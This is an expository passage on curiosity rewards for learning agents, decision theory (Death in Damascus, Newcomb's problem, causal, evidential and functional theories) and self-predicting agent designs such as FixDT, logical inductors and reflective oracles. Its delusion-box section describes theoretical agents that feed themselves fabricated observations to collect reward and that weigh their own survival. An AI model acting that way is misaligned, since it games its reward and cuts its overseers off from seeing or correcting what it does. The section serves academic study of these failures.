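Rewarding improvement held up best against noise, but four of the six rival methods explored more than it did when there was no noise. Its lead over rewarding disagreement in the noisy version is also uncertain, because each method was run only five times and the results for improvement varied widely.

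In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) set the reward to the current error minus an estimate of the error that will remain when learning is complete. A second model, the critic, learns this estimate from the errors that remain just after each update. On the panel of lights, the error remaining after learning is 0 for "next" and 0.5 for "shuffle". The corrected rewards after n tries are therefore 2/(n + 3) for "next" and, on average, 1/(2(n + 3)) for "shuffle". After equal numbers of tries, the average reward for "shuffle" is a quarter of the reward for "next", and both shrink towards zero as n grows.

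Schmidhuber's two rewards from 1991 are special cases of this formula. If the estimate of the remaining error is always zero, the reward is the agent's whole prediction error. If the estimate is the error after one more update, the reward is the reduction in error from that update.

Bhaskara and Wang tested the method in a small grid world, where it produced a more accurate model in less time than rewards based on raw prediction error, RND or how rarely a place had been visited. They did not compare it with disagreement among several models, which requires more computation. They also point out that a limited model will never learn some patterns that a better one could. The critic treats the resulting errors as noise, so the agent stops seeking out those patterns too. Bhaskara and Wang consider this an efficient use of a small model, but it makes the agent's curiosity depend on its ability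 to learn.

### Agents that avoid surprise

The prediction-seeking agent would keep pressing "next", because it can predict every result once it knows the cycle, but can predict the result of "shuffle" only half the time. It still has to learn a little at first about which parts of its environment are predictable.

Ring and Orseau gave their agents an easier way to avoid surprise, a device they called a delusion box. It sits between the agent and the rest of the world and changes the agent's observations according to any program the agent gives it. The prediction-seeking agent programs the box to show something simple, such as an endless row of zeros. It then predicts every observation correctly but no longer observes the rest of the world.

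The knowledge-seeking agent does not keep using the box, because it learns nothing from the output of a program it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau say that the surprise-seeking agent cannot gain from the box either, but this depends on the agent having an ideal predictor. If the predictor were an ordinary program, the agent could program the box with the diagonal construction and surprise itself forever. Orseau acknowledged in the interview that staring at a detuned television could count as self-delusion, so a knowledge-seeking agent that avoids the box may still be deluded if its world contains noise.

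If the environment can also alter the agent's code, staying behind the box becomes dangerous. The prediction-seeking agent must survive to keep making correct predictions, and to survive it may have to look at the world, which exposes it to things it cannot predict. Ring and Orseau call this a "cruel dilemma" and think the agent may find the box appealing anyway. The knowledge-seeking agent also tries to survive, because it cannot choose informative actions after losing its code, but it gets no reward for survival alone.

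### Wanting surprise for itself

An agent may want surprise for its own sake, or only because surprising observations tend to be informative. The difference matters most when there is nothing left to learn. The table shows what four agents would do with the panel after learning how both buttons work. The fourth agent also cares about another task.

| What the agent wants | Average reward for "next" | Average reward for "shuffle" | What it does |
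|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 1 | 0.5 | Presses "next" |
| Improbable observations | 0 | 0.5 | Presses "shuffle" |
| Information | 0 | 0 | Has no preference |
| Success at another task, with information as a means | 0 | 0 | Leaves the panel and does the task |

In reinforcement learning, curiosity is usually a means to doing better at a task. The agent's total reward is its task reward plus a multiple of its curiosity reward, so if the curiosity reward fades with learning, only the task reward remains. In Hou and colleagues' test on *Montezuma's Revenge*, the curiosity reward declined as the agent ran out of new places to explore, then jumped when it entered an unfamiliar area. If the agent were rewarded for prediction error itself, a source of noise would keep providing rewards that compete with the task, however much the agent had learned.

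Some agents more explicitly treat curiosity as a means to reward. AIXI, the theoretical agent on which Ring and Orseau modelled theirs, maximises ordinary reward and can stop exploring too soon. In one of Aslanides and colleagues' mazes, an approximation of AIXI settled beside a poor dispenser and never found a better one. A variant called BayesExp also maximises ordinary reward, but it switches to seeking information for a while whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which the designer can lower over time. Unlike AIXI, BayesExp eventually does as well on average as an agent that knew its environment from the start.

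In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, however, Orseau's original aim was to design an agent that would need no teacher to reward it, because its only goal was to explore its world completely. If such an agent finishes exploring, it has no other reason to act, which is why the information-seeking agent in the maze wandered at random.

Of these agents, only those that want improbable observations for their own sake have an anti-inductive preference. The information-seeking agent gained 0.082 bits of information from the red light it had expected and would gain nothing from later surprises produced by a fair button. People may often be more like this agent. Hou and colleagues took their idea from a 2021 finding that people who are exploring tend to look where they are learning most. The reader of detective stories could test which kind of agent she resembles by reading a novel whose author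 chose the murderer by drawing lots. If she wants only to be surprised, it would suit her as well as any other novel, but it would not help her if she wants to get better at spotting clues.

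## Choosing when one's own choice is evidence against it

A reader who has learned to guess the murderer in one author's mysteries can switch to another author. It is harder to escape a forecast of one's own choice, because the forecaster may have expected the option one switches to.

*Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) made an old story of this kind familiar to philosophers. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then tells the man that he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, but Death finds him there the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because he already knew that their appointment was in Aleppo.

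Philosophers turn the story into a decision problem by supposing that Death must go to the city named in his appointment book. He filled in the book yesterday, using a perfect forecast of the man's choice. The man knows this, and he will live only if he and Death are in different cities. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) discusses a version in which the man values his life at $1,000 and the journey costs $1.

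| | Book says Damascus | Book says Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 1,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 999 | −1 |

The more he leans towards staying, the more likely it is that the book lists Damascus, and the better Aleppo looks, but leaning towards Aleppo makes Damascus look better. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, quote Gibbard and Harper's summary: "Thinking he will do one is reason for doing the other."

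### An ordinary wish to live

Like the people of Nineveh, the man wants to live and has no particular wish to prove a prediction wrong, but his payoffs have the same form as the driver's utility function. The two cities are worth 0 and −1 by themselves, and being somewhere Death did not predict adds 1,000. Since this bonus far exceeds the difference between the cities, he meets Scriven's condition for a contrapredictive agent. Under the earlier formula, the self-consistent forecast is that he stays with probability 1/2 + 1/2,000, or 50.05 per cent.

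Anyone who wants an ordinary good, such as money or survival, faces the same problem if a predictor has put it where he does not expect them to go.

### Causal and evidential reasons

The two main theories of rational choice disagree about what the man should compare. Causal decision theory compares what each option would bring about, holding fixed whatever the choice cannot affect. Evidential decision theory compares how well things are likely to go, given that the agent takes each option. Apart from a term for what the agent has observed, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write the two quantities as

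causal: E[U | do(D = d)]

evidential: E[U | D = d]

where E stands for the average, U for utility, D for the decision and d for one of the options. The "do" means imagining that someone sets the decision from outside, so that it no longer carries information about earlier events.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem. An agent may take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a clear box containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. On the evidential calculation, taking only the closed box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. On the causal calculation, taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains, because its contents are already fixed.

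A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best, on the causal calculation, once the agent is sure she will make it. Taking both boxes is ratifiable, because an agent who is sure she will take both expects the closed box to be empty and would rather have $1,000 than nothing.

In the Damascus case, neither choice is ratifiable. If the man is sure he will stay, he is sure that Death will be in Damascus, so staying is worth 0 and fleeing is worth 999. If he is sure he will flee, fleeing is worth −1 and staying is worth 1,000. The evidential calculation still favors staying, because he gets 0 given that he stays and −1 given that he flees.

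### Deliberating until the options tie

Some causal decision theorists reply that the man should not act on his first calculation. James Joyce holds that an agent should act on her estimates only if they take account of all the freely available evidence about what her acts would cause. Her estimates are themselves part of that evidence. If the man notices that Aleppo looks better, he should become more confident that he will go there, and therefore that Death will too.

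Joyce and Frank Arntzenius both build on a model of deliberation that Brian Skyrms published in 1990. Let p be the man's credence, or degree of confidence, that he will stay. Death is a perfect predictor, so p is also his credence that Death will be in Damascus. Staying is then worth 1,000(1 − p) and fleeing is worth 1,000p − 1.

Levinstein and Soares start the agent at 90 per cent. They do not specify an exact rule for revising p, and require only that he become more confident that he will choose the act that looks better, without immediately becoming certain of it. Suppose, for illustration, that he shifts his credence by one percentage point for every $40 difference between the two values.

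| Round | Credence in staying | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 100 | 899 |
| 2 | 70.0% | 300 | 699 |
| 3 | 60.0% | 400 | 599 |
| 4 | 55.0% | 450 | 549 |
| 5 | 52.5% | 475 | 524 |
| In the limit | 50.05% | 499.5 | 499.5 |

At 50.05 per cent the options tie, so he has no reason to revise further. If his steps are too large, he swings back and forth without ever reaching that point, as the radio station's forecasts did with excitable listeners.

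### What to do at the tie

Causal decision theorists disagree about what the man should do next. Levinstein and Soares report that Joyce thinks he may go to either city, while Arntzenius thinks the theory ultimately tells him what to believe but not which act is rational. Levinstein and Soares find Arntzenius's answer unattractive because they want a decision theory to guide action.

The man could also let a mental coin decide, with a 50.05 per cent chance of staying. But Death is a perfect predictor, so he must foresee how the coin will land, even though the man cannot. The man therefore dies whether he stays or flees, and almost half the time he also pays a dollar to flee.

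At the tie he values each city at about 500, as if he had an even chance of living, though he believes he is certain to die. Arif Ahmed devised a case in which this mismatch leaves him worse off by more than a dollar. Travel to Aleppo is now free, and a stranger offers to sell the man a truly random coin for $1. Death can foresee whether he will buy the coin but not how it will land. He is sure to die without the coin and has an even chance of living with it.

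By the causal calculation, he should refuse the coin. Death is in one city or the other, so going to at least one of them has an expected value of 500 or more. The coin's price is 1, so letting it choose has an expected value of only 499. Yet people who bought the coin would average 499, while people who refused it would average nothing.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares propose that an agent should compare the possible outputs of her decision procedure. Two working calculators give the same answer to the same sum, although neither affects the other. Similarly, Death's forecast is accurate because it depends on what the man's procedure will produce. When he imagines fleeing, he should also imagine that Death's book lists Aleppo. Staying is then worth 0 and fleeing −1, so he stays unless the random coin is for sale, in which case he buys it.

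They call this functional decision theory. In the notation of MacDermott and colleagues, it replaces the decision D with the rule that produces it, so the intervention changes both the agent's act and any forecast based on the rule.

Evidential and functional decision theory recommend the same acts in Damascus, but they can disagree. In one of Levinstein and Soares's examples, a householder hears a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An accurate and honest predictor knows whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not. Once she has the letter, paying is evidence that she has no termites, so an evidential decision theorist pays. A functional decision theorist refuses, because her decision procedure can affect whether the letter arrives but not whether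 she has termites.

In functional decision theory, an agent evaluates an option she will reject by imagining that a fixed mathematical procedure gives an output it does not actually give. Levinstein and Soares concede that nobody has a full theory of such suppositions, or of how similar two procedures must be for one to count as a version of the other.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects the theory's starting point. He holds that in Newcomb's problem it is rational to take both boxes because this guarantees $1,000 more than taking one, even though most people who take one leave with a million. On this view, the setup rewards people for being irrational, and their wealth does not show that they chose well.

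Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a problem is unfair only if it rewards or punishes agents for how they decide, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to which boxes they will take. They admit that the distinction is hard to state precisely. In one of their examples, a game punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of a particular functional decision theorist. She always loses, while agents who use other theories may win, so the game seems to treat her unfairly even though it punishes only acts.

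Schwarz's defence also seems weaker for Ahmed's coin than for Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer can say that the one-boxer had a million dollars within reach and the two-boxer did not. But people who buy Ahmed's coin and people who refuse it all have one safe city and one deadly city to choose from, so neither group has better options.

### The best policy and the equilibrium

Death foresees which city the man will choose. A weaker predictor might know only the probabilities, as the driver's passenger would if he knew how she used her die but could not foresee the roll. Let the roads again be worth 5 and 3, with a largest bonus of 3. If she turns left with probability p, he forecasts p, and her average utility is

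W(p) = p[5 + 3(1 − p)] + (1 − p)[3 + 3p] = 3 + 8p − 6p²

The slope of W is 8 − 12p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The best policy is to turn left with probability 2/3, which gives W = 3 + 16/3 − 8/3, or about 5.67. W is only 5.5 at the self-consistent forecast found earlier, p = 5/6.

The two answers differ because deliberation treats the forecast as fixed. If he forecasts 2/3, turning left is worth 6 and turning right 5, so deliberation raises her probability of turning left until it reaches 5/6, where the roads tie. But as she becomes likelier to turn left, his forecast rises too, which reduces her bonus on the road she usually takes. At 2/3, her gain from a small increase in p, which puts her on the better road more often, equals her loss from the higher forecast.

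For any two roads, with values v_1 and v_2 and a large enough bonus k, the two probabilities are

equilibrium: 1/2 + (v_1 − v_2)/(2k)

best policy: 1/2 + (v_1 − v_2)/(4k)

The best policy is thus half as far from an even chance as the equilibrium, and it starts to involve mixing at a smaller bonus. With a bonus of 1.5, a driver in equilibrium always turns left, for a value of 5, but a policy of turning left five times in six is worth about 5.08.

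The two calculations are easy to confuse. The forum post *[Error]: Statistical Death in Damascus* imagines an assistant to Death who knows the man's probabilities but not his actual choice. It concluded that Joyce's equilibrium theory and functional decision theory give the same answer about how to face him. Its author then marked the post as mistaken because it had set the man's probability equal to the assistant's before differentiating instead of afterwards. Setting them equal first gives the best policy, fleeing with probability 49.975 per cent, while setting them equal afterwards gives Joyce's equilibrium of 49.95 per cent. The corrected post, *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step*, argues that adding a step with no causal consequences turns Joyce's theory into functional decision theory, so that Joyce's theory is a partial version of it.

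The table lists the recommendations for the driver, who may choose any probability. In the last column, the passenger also foresees how the driver's die will land, so the driver never earns a bonus.

| Theory | Passenger knows only her probabilities | Passenger foresees the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, with deliberation | Left with probability 5/6, worth 5.5 | Left with probability 5/6, worth 4.67 |
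| Evidential | Left with probability 2/3, worth 5.67 | Always left, worth 5 |
| Functional | Left with probability 2/3, worth 5.67 | Always left, worth 5 |

The evidential entries assume that she chooses how to use the die and then obeys it, but obeying may be difficult. When the die tells her to turn right, the passenger's forecast is already 2/3, so turning left would be worth 6 and turning right only 5. If she would disobey and turn left, a passenger who knew this would have forecast "left" with certainty, and she would get 5. A functional decision theorist chooses the whole rule, including what to do after each roll, so she turns right.

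A causal decision theorist would also choose 2/3 if she could bind herself before the passenger made his forecast, because her decision would then cause the forecast. She settles for 5/6 only if she decides after he has made it.

### The adversarial offer

In the Death in Damascus problem, the victim has to be in one city or the other. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which the agent can walk away at no cost, but a causal decision theorist still chooses an option that loses money on average.

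A seller offers two closed boxes at $1 each. The buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, and both of them know that her predictions are 75 per cent accurate. The buyer has no source of randomness that she cannot foresee. Whichever box he buys has a 25 per cent chance of containing $3, so he loses 25 cents on average:

0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25

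In the causal calculation, the contents do not depend on his choice. Let p_1 and p_2 be his credences that she predicted he would buy the first or the second box, and p_0 his credence that she predicted he would buy neither. The first box contains money with probability p_0 + p_2 and the second with probability p_0 + p_1. These probabilities add up to 1 + p_0, so at least one is a half or more. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him, so he buys it for $1, and immediately afterwards he realises that it is probably empty.

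Oesterheld and Conitzer also make the average loss certain. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer can predict on Monday that he will buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays. He would have lost nothing by refusing both offers. An evidential decision theorist who expected to reason causally on Tuesday would also pay on Monday, so the mistake is in Tuesday's choice.

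The seller needs very little skill, which weakens the reply that nobody could predict such a buyer. If she is right 55 per cent of the time, she can put $2.10 in a box instead of $3 and still profit. The buyer then values at least one box at $1.05 or more, but whichever he buys will return only 94.5 cents on average. People who try to be unpredictable are often easier to predict than this. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61 per cent more often than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer were a deterministic computer program, a seller with its source code could predict it perfectly.

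A buyer who chose between the boxes by tossing a coin that the seller couldn't predict would gain 50 cents on average. But under causal decision theory he never strictly prefers to toss the coin. He is willing to toss it only when both boxes have the same expected value, and he could just as well break such ties by taking the first box, a habit the seller would soon learn.

The seller can also punish randomising. If she leaves both boxes empty when she predicts that the buyer will toss a coin, he may expect empty boxes and decline to buy. If instead she watches him and empties both boxes when she sees him toss a coin, the toss causes him to lose his dollar, so he chooses without one and her original scheme works again.

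In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz objects that Oesterheld and Conitzer evaluate the boxes by the buyer's opinions before he deliberates. In Schwarz's preferred version of causal decision theory, a choice must look best at the moment of choosing. Buying either box fails this test because the other box then looks better, and walking away fails because both boxes then look full. The buyer should therefore stay undecided. If the seller cannot predict how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and does better than an evidential decision theorist, who buys nothing.

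This reply requires the buyer's choice to be unpredictable in a way that the original case rules out. Schwarz agrees that no option is stable if the seller can foresee how the buyer's indecision will end. He thinks walking away is intuitively better than buying a box, though he could understand someone who said that rationality neither permits nor forbids anything here.

Indecision does not help a causal decision theorist in a case of Dmitri Gallow's that Schwarz discusses in the same post. The agent takes one of three boxes, arranged in a cycle, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next. A reliable predictor has left empty the box she expects him to end up with, put $100 in the one after it and put a $100 debt in the one before. If he keeps his box, he can be confident that it is empty and that the next contains $100. If he swaps, he can be confident that he exchanged a $100 debt for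 an empty box. Either way, swapping looks $40 better to him than keeping. Swapping is therefore ratifiable, but it leaves him $60 poorer, while an evidential decision theorist keeps the first box and breaks even. Schwarz finds this case more problematic than the adversarial offer, but argues that, like Newcomb's problem, its setup favours evidential decision theorists.

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider two ways to repair causal decision theory. The buyer could follow the plan he would have committed to on Monday, which avoids the 20-cent loss but does not help when he faces only one offer. A more promising repair lets him hold a range of probabilities, some making the first box probably empty and others the second. If he judges each option by its worst case across that range, he buys neither box, and he can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The drawback is that he turns down two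 bets even though he knows that any single assignment of probabilities would make at least one of them favourable.

### Whether a chooser can forecast her own choice

The man in Damascus started with a 90 per cent credence that he would stay, but some philosophers deny that he can have such a credence while he is still deciding. According to the blog post *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi hold that nobody can assign a probability to an act while treating it as a live option, but Joyce and Alan Hájek disagree.

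One worry about letting agents assign probabilities to their own acts is that an agent might treat "I will probably do this" as a reason to do it. Joyce agrees that this would be a fallacy but sees no need to ban the probabilities. An act's expected utility depends on how likely each outcome is if the agent performs the act, not on how likely she is to perform it.

That answer suits most decisions but not the ones in this section. In Damascus, the man's credence that he will stay changes his credence about where Death will be, and so changes the value of both cities. A driver who wants to do something other than what she expects of herself has a utility function that includes the probability of her act. The blog post makes a similar point about Bob, who enjoys acting against predictions. Bob does not seem to commit a fallacy when he considers what he or others expect him to do.

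Certainty about one's own act causes problems for both theories, since it can be self-fulfilling for an evidential decision theorist and self-defeating for a causal one. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Spohn with the observation that an evidential decision theorist with extreme credences can be made to do anything. If she is certain that she will take one box, she cannot calculate what would be likely if she took two, because she gives taking two a probability of zero. So she takes one box. In Death in Damascus, a causal decision theorist who is certain that he will stay has a reason to leave.

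Refusing to form a credence about his own choice also has a drawback, because the man then cannot calculate the value of either city. If he knows that Death is always right, a 60 per cent credence that Death will be in Damascus commits him to a 60 per cent credence that he will stay there, so he must give up both. He could instead judge each city by its worst case, as in the second repair for the buyer. He would then stay and save the dollar, since the worst case is 0 in Damascus and −1 in Aleppo.

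Donald MacKay, a physicist who later studied the brain, argued that a forecast of someone's choice can be correct even though the chooser is not obliged to accept it. Suppose an observer calculates from the state of a driver's brain that she will turn left. If she came to believe him, her brain would no longer be in the state he had studied, and she might turn right. He could look for a forecast that would come true if she believed it, but its truth would then depend on her believing it, so she would not be mistaken to reject it. On MacKay's argument, she can still forecast her own turn, but there is no forecast that she would be wrong to reject.

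Bob defeats predictions as reliably as Ismael's box, so no forecast would come true once he had heard it. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* also considers a Bob who makes the forecast himself. If he cannot help forming an accurate forecast between deciding and acting, he can never rebel against it, however much he would like to. The driver can forecast her own choice accurately if her bonus shrinks gradually and she has a die. She can expect to turn left with probability 5/6, find the two roads equally good, and roll the die to choose left with that probability. Until she rolls, she still does not know which road she will take. A proposed decision theory called FixDT has the agent choose among beliefs that would come true in this way.

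## Agent designs for self-prediction

The driver can forecast her own turn if her bonus shrinks gradually as her forecast rises. Suppose instead that it vanishes all at once, so that she turns left whenever she thinks a left turn less than 50 per cent likely, and turns right otherwise. For her, "I will turn left" behaves exactly like this sentence:

X: The agent's probability for X is below one half.

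Suppose X is true exactly when an agent gives it a probability below one half. If the agent gives X a probability of 0.3, X is true, and the accurate probability would have been 1. If it gives X a probability of one half or 1, X is false, and the accurate probability would have been 0. No exact probability is stable, because the reaction function, which maps each forecast to the accurate probability, drops from 1 to 0 at one half without ever equalling the forecast.

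X is a relative of the liar paradox, "This sentence is not true." *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a more practical version. A mapmaker wants to draw the final route of an unfinished road, but the builders will see the map and deliberately build a different one. An agent that is part of the world it reasons about can face the same problem when its beliefs affect what happens.

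### FixDT

Fixed-point decision theory (FixDT) represents an agent's beliefs as a function b instead of the usual probability distribution over outcomes. For each distribution p that the agent might adopt, b(p) is the distribution it thinks would then be accurate, so b is the agent's estimate of the reaction function. If the agent thinks its beliefs don't influence events, b returns the same distribution for every p.

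The agent must adopt a distribution that b returns unchanged, and if there are several, it takes the one with the highest expected utility:

choose p to maximise E_p[U], subject to b(p) = p

The newspaper that forecast bank runs would be correct if it announced 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. If it used FixDT and wanted the bank to survive, it would announce 0.1.

FixDT requires b to be continuous, since Brouwer's theorem then guarantees a fixed point. An agent with an accurate belief about X has no fixed point, so it must replace the sudden drop in b with a steep slope. For example, it might believe that X is certain if X's probability is below 0.49 and impossible if it is above 0.51, with the chance of X falling linearly in between. The fixed point is then 0.5. The justification is that an agent cannot know its own probabilities exactly. But the smoothed belief is wrong at this fixed point, because X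 is false if its probability is exactly 0.5.

FixDT does not include an efficient way to find the fixed points. Repeated revision won't work for X, because the slope of −50 would move any slightly inaccurate forecast further from the fixed point. An exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical, because the agent needs to find every fixed point to choose the best, and a distribution over only 20 yes-or-no events has to cover more than a million combinations.

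### Actions as beliefs that come true

In FixDT, an agent can act by adopting a self-fulfilling belief. Suppose a circuit reads a robot's probability p that its motor will run, and runs the motor with probability 3p² − 2p³. The fixed points, where these two probabilities are equal, are 0, 1/2 and 1. If the robot wants the motor to run, it adopts a probability of 1, and the motor runs. The robot needs no separate list of actions, because an action is an event that its beliefs can bring about.

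If the circuit instead ran the motor with probability 1 − p, the only fixed point would be p = 1/2. The robot could still forecast the motor correctly, but with only one accurate forecast, it would have nothing to choose. A driver who always does the opposite of what she expects is in the same position.

The forum post *On decision-prediction fixed points* similarly suggests that an agent with a good enough model of itself decides by predicting what it will do. Its example is self-confidence. Someone who believes she can improve works at it and improves, while someone who doubts it doesn't try and stays the same. Either belief comes true, so she should choose the more productive one. A commenter objected that a person can know exactly what she will do and still wish she would do something else. This is a fair objection to equating prediction with decision, and it applies to anyone who wants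 her own forecast to fail.

### Can an agent learn its fixed points?

The robot also has to learn how the circuit works, and it observes only whether the motor runs, not the probability. If it forecasts 90 per cent, the motor runs 97.2 per cent of the time, so hypotheses that favored a higher forecast gain credit, and the forecast moves towards the attracting fixed point at 100 per cent. If it forecasts 60 per cent, the motor runs 64.8 per cent of the time, so a hypothesis that favored a forecast of 50 per cent loses credit. This happens even though 50 per cent is also a fixed point, because it repels nearby forecasts.

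An agent can also overlook a good fixed point after settling on a bad one. Suppose the newspaper forecasts a 90 per cent chance of a bank run and gives a lot of weight to the false hypothesis that any forecast makes the chance of a run halfway between that forecast and 90 per cent. With enough weight on this hypothesis, the good fixed point of 10 per cent is not a fixed point of the newspaper's beliefs. The hypothesis is correct when the forecast is 90 per cent, so nothing the newspaper observes while making that forecast will count against it.

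Participants in an online discussion of FixDT disagreed about how serious this is. One compared it to a world where doing a handstand under a full moon, with a burning banknote between one's toes, would create utopia. No agent would find this out, he argued, and we don't usually consider that a flaw. He also thought that an agent could locate a repelling fixed point by checking forecasts on either side of it. For the robot's motor, a forecast of 40 per cent leads to a result below 40, and a forecast of 60 per cent to a result above 60, so if the response is continuous, there must be a fixed point in between. The robot can approach it by moving its forecast in the opposite direction to the error.

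The reply was that this search would require the agent to adopt forecasts it expects to be wrong, which FixDT forbids. A hypothesis that holds the agent at a repelling point also gains no reliable credit for it, and eventually loses its influence. The critic answered that once the agent adopts the fixed point, any hypothesis that contradicts it makes a wrong prediction and loses credit. Both sides seem partly right. Observations at a repelling point are evidence that it exists, but the agent must reach the point and stay there long enough to make them.

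Another participant saw nothing wrong with using only attracting fixed points. He sketched an agent that observes two systems, one under its control and the other a fair coin, and learns from their records which is which. But the attracting fixed points may be the bad ones. If there are always slightly more bank runs than a news network predicts, honest corrections will lead the network to predict more and more bank runs. The network could reduce its published figures by 10 per cent to prevent this, but viewers who noticed would add the 10 per cent back.

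### Logical inductors

Logical inductors, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assign probabilities to mathematical sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them. The probabilities are prices in an imaginary market where computer programs trade shares that pay $1 if a given sentence is true. A logical inductor sets prices so that no reasonably fast trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

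The market can price sentences like X if we use a new one each day: "Today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents." If the price kept returning to 40 cents, the sentence would be true each time, so a trader could keep buying shares forever and make 60 cents on each. If the price kept returning to 60 cents, the sentence would be false each time, and a trader could profit by selling. Prices must therefore converge to 50 cents.

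A price of 49.99 cents still makes that day's sentence true, but a trader can't double its money by buying only when the price is below 50 cents, because the number of shares it orders must vary continuously with the price. It must order nearly the same amount at two prices just above and just below 50 cents if they are close enough. This continuity also lets the inductor use Brouwer's theorem to find prices at which the traders' combined orders cannot make a significant profit.

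Each day's sentence is still either true or false, and a price near 50 cents does not reveal which. The traders cannot exploit the error because they cannot reliably predict whether the price will be above or below 50 cents.

A computer could run a logical inductor, unlike an ideal agent with perfect knowledge of its own probabilities. But the known algorithm is far too slow to use, because it has to simulate a growing collection of traders and search for prices that suit all of them.

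### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (2015) describes an oracle, an imaginary device that programs can query about one another, including programs that toss coins or query the oracle themselves. Each query consists of a program M and a number p. The oracle returns 1 if the probability that M outputs 1 is greater than p, and 0 if it is less than p. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random.

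*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) illustrates this with a "liar" machine. The machine queries an oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered 1, the machine would always output 0, and if it always answered 0, the machine would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers 1 half the time, the machine also outputs 1 half the time. That probability is exactly at the threshold, where the oracle may answer randomly.

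Thresholds other than one half work the same way. If the machine queries the oracle with a threshold of 0.7, the oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.3, and the machine then outputs 1 with probability 0.7. In Simon's square, random answers fill the gap where the reaction function drops, so its graph crosses the diagonal.

The driver and her passenger could both use such an oracle. She asks whether he is more likely than not to write "left", and turns right if the answer is yes and left if it is no. He asks whether she is more likely than not to turn left, and writes "left" if the answer is yes and "right" if it is no. If she were more likely to turn left, he would write "left" and she would turn right, which is a contradiction. Assuming she is more likely to turn right leads to a similar contradiction. The only consistent result is that each chooses left with probability one half, as in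 the equilibrium of matching pennies.

The oracle must also handle programs that might run forever, and *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) gives a definition that covers them. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle may treat the program's probability of outputting 1 as any fixed number from 0.3 to 0.5, and it uses that number to answer questions about every threshold. It uses fresh randomness for each question, so a program that asks the same question twice may get different answers when the threshold equals the fixed number.

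No program can replace the oracle, or even always calculate, to within 1/3, how likely the oracle is to answer 1. If a program could, someone could use it to write a machine that calculates this figure for the question of whether the machine's own probability of outputting 1 is above one half. The machine outputs 0 if the figure is above one half, and 1 otherwise. If it outputs 0, the oracle must always answer 0, so the figure should have been at most 1/3, but it was above one half. Outputting 1 leads to a similar contradiction. This is the diagonal construction again, and random answers do not prevent the contradiction because the machine bases its output on the calculated figure instead of an actual answer.

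The oracle is less powerful than it may appear. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that some reflective oracle is "limit computable", meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to the oracle's answer probabilities, though there may be no way to tell when a guess is close enough. Reflective oracles cannot be used to solve the halting problem, because their random answers hide the information needed.

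The three designs deal with X in the following ways.

| Design | Probability for X | What makes this possible | Computational cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixDT | 1/2 | The agent's belief about X changes continuously | A search for fixed points, with no general shortcut |
| Logical inductor | Approaches 1/2 over a series of such sentences | Traders' orders change continuously with the price | Computable, but far too slow to use |
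| Reflective oracle | 1/2, if a machine's output plays the part of X | Random answers at the threshold | Not computable, except in the limit |

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can also choose badly because it proves what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent knows its own program, cares only about money, and searches for proofs of what it would get by taking each bill. If it finds a proof that taking $5 is better, it takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10.

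Surprisingly, if the agent searches for long enough, it takes the $5. Let P be the statement

"If the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0."

Suppose there is a proof of P. The agent finds it and takes $5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because in logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, and the agent did not take $10. A proof of P would therefore make P true. By Löb's theorem, if a proof system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, it can also prove P. So the proof exists, and the agent finds it and takes $5.

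The agent rejects the $10 because of what it proves about taking it, but the proof works only because the agent rejects the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. Using probabilities does not help if the agent is certain of its choice, as the evidential decision theorist was when she was sure she would take one box.

### The chicken rule

The chicken rule prevents this by making the agent defy its own proofs. The agent follows three steps:

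1. Search for a proof that it will not take a particular action. If it finds one, take that action immediately.
2. Otherwise, search for proofs of what each action would lead to.
3. Take the action with the best proven result.

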